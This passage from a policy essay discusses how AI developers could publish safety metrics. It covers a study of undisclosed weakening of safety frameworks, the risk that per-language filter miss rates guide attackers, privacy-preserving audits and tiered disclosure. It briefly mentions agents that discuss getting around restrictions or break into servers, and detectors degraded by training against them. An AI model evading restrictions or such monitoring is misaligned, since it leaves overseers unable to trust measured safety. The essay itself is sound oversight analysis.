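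The parallel with disclosure rules is close for figures based on what a model writes about its own behaviour, such as how often an agent discusses getting around a restriction. It is weaker for figures based on results. A dose above the label's maximum is dangerous however the chatbot words it, and a server records a break-in whether or not the agent mentions it. A disclosure rule also puts pressure on managers, not directly on the model, so the problem arises only if the company trains the model against the detector that produces the published figure or a very similar one.

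A rule could therefore require companies to keep one detector for measurement only. The drawback is that the best detector might also be the most useful one for training. If people instead read a random sample each period to check the detector, companies could train with any detector.

### Changes that companies don't announce

Companies have already changed their safety promises in ways that readers would struggle to notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) draws on every public version Zhu could find of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks, along with the companies' own explanations of the changes. It traces 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the scope of a commitment, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

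Zhu then considered whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about each change. Four of the 12 pairs came from xAI, which published no explanations, so he could calculate a rate only for the other eight, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's explanation disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or the general type of commitment, but not how it changed | 134 | 34% |
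| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to disclose 30% of the changes if the middle row counts as disclosure, or 64% under the stricter standard, which excludes it. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Under the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

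One change closely resembles the redefined event in the example above. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the "2x" and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could have checked whether research had doubled in speed, but people can disagree about what counts as "substantially" faster.

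The exact percentages are uncertain. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the study, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more about whether the company had mentioned it at all, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. The finding that most changes weakened commitments also held up well. Incomplete announcements do not show that the companies meant to hide anything, since whoever writes the explanation may describe the changes they care about most.

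The stricter rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those after it. Three pairs before and five after are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. SB 53 requires companies to explain why they changed a framework, but not to list each change. Anthropic has often gone further by publishing a marked-up copy showing every edit, but not for its largest revision.

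The same remedy would work for operating metrics. A company could publish a marked-up copy of its definitions and reviewers' instructions, and calculate the figure with both the old and new methods for one period, as it would for a new classifier. If the old method gave 900 and the new one 360, readers would know that the change of method caused the whole drop.

### The case against publishing everything

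Some figures could help attackers. If a company disclosed that its biology filter misses 1% of test requests in English and 20% in another language, attackers would know which language to try. An overall miss rate of 2% would help them much less, so the company could publish that and send the breakdown to the regulator. Even overall rates would show attackers which company has the weakest filter, so it may be best to publish them after a delay of a few months, though this only helps if the company has fixed the weakness by then.

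Companies also worry about trade secrets, which is reasonable when a figure shows, for example, how much of their research is now done by AI. But regulators have ways to handle commercially valuable data. Under the Commission's July 2026 order, chatbot companies and other competitors that get Google's search data must accept contracts and audits, according to PPC Land. Giving data to an auditor who doesn't compete with the company seems much less risky than giving it to competitors. The comparison is limited because the order rests on Google's dominance of web search, and few AI developers are in a similar position.

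The same order shows how hard it is to protect privacy without destroying the data's usefulness. Google proposed anonymizing searches with a method that removed almost every rare one, and the Commission rejected it. Google replied that the Commission's own plan had "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*. Google has an interest in keeping its data, but the privacy risk is real. It is greater for chatbots, because someone who describes an illness, a job and a divorce in one long conversation may be identifiable even after the company removes their name.

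For this reason, conversations should probably stay on the company's computers, where auditors and researchers could analyse them in a sealed system and take away only totals. Burnat and Davidson recommend this, along with differential privacy, which adds a small random amount to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. An error of 10 hardly matters in a total of 35,000, but it would make a total of 12 almost useless, so only people working inside the sealed system would be able to see rare harms.

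Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones, because the number of conversations reviewers need to read depends on how rare the harm is, not on how many users the company has. In the earlier example, a pharmacist took about 830 hours to review 10,000 conversations about medicine doses, which comes to $83,000 at $100 an hour. Doing the same for ten kinds of harm twice a year would cost about $1.7 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $500 million and a third of revenue for one with $5 million. Exempting companies below a threshold solves most of this problem, although a small company's chatbot can still be dangerous to the people who use it.

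The objection that seems hardest to answer is that publishing these figures penalizes the companies that look hardest for problems. If one company reviews 2 million agent tasks and finds 200 violations, while another reviews 100,000 and finds 20, journalists will probably report that the first has ten times as many. But its rate is one in 10,000, half its competitor's. Publishing the number of tasks reviewed would correct this for careful readers. It would not correct for a worse detector at the second company, which only the detectors' error rates would reveal. Even with both figures published, a company that doesn't look for a problem has no violations of that kind to report, so the rule has to specify what companies must look for.

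### Different figures for different readers

Many of these objections apply to publishing the figures, but not to every form of disclosure. A rule could require developers to give different readers different amounts of detail about the same measurement, as in this example for dangerous advice about medicine doses.

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The rate, its margin of error, the definition and any change in method |
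| The regulator | The same by language and model version, with the classifier's error rates |
| Auditors | The sampled conversations, the reviewers' labels and the code, on the company's computers |
| Approved researchers | Answers to their own questions, as totals from the sealed system |

This arrangement protects fairly well against attackers and the loss of trade secrets, because the most sensitive details go only to a few people who are legally required to keep them confidential. It only partly protects privacy, since auditors still read some conversations. It probably adds to costs, because the company has to prepare several versions of its disclosures and host visitors. A company that finds problems and reports them confidentially would also avoid bad headlines, though it could still be investigated.

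If fewer people see the details, the public also has to trust those people. A regulator might receive a worrying figure and do nothing, and nobody outside would know. To reduce this risk, auditors could publish a signed opinion on whether each public figure is accurate, and the regulator could report every year how many figures it had made companies correct. The regulator should also decide what stays confidential, because a company would have an incentive to classify too much. The redacted audit reports that Illinois requires will at least let readers see how much is missing.
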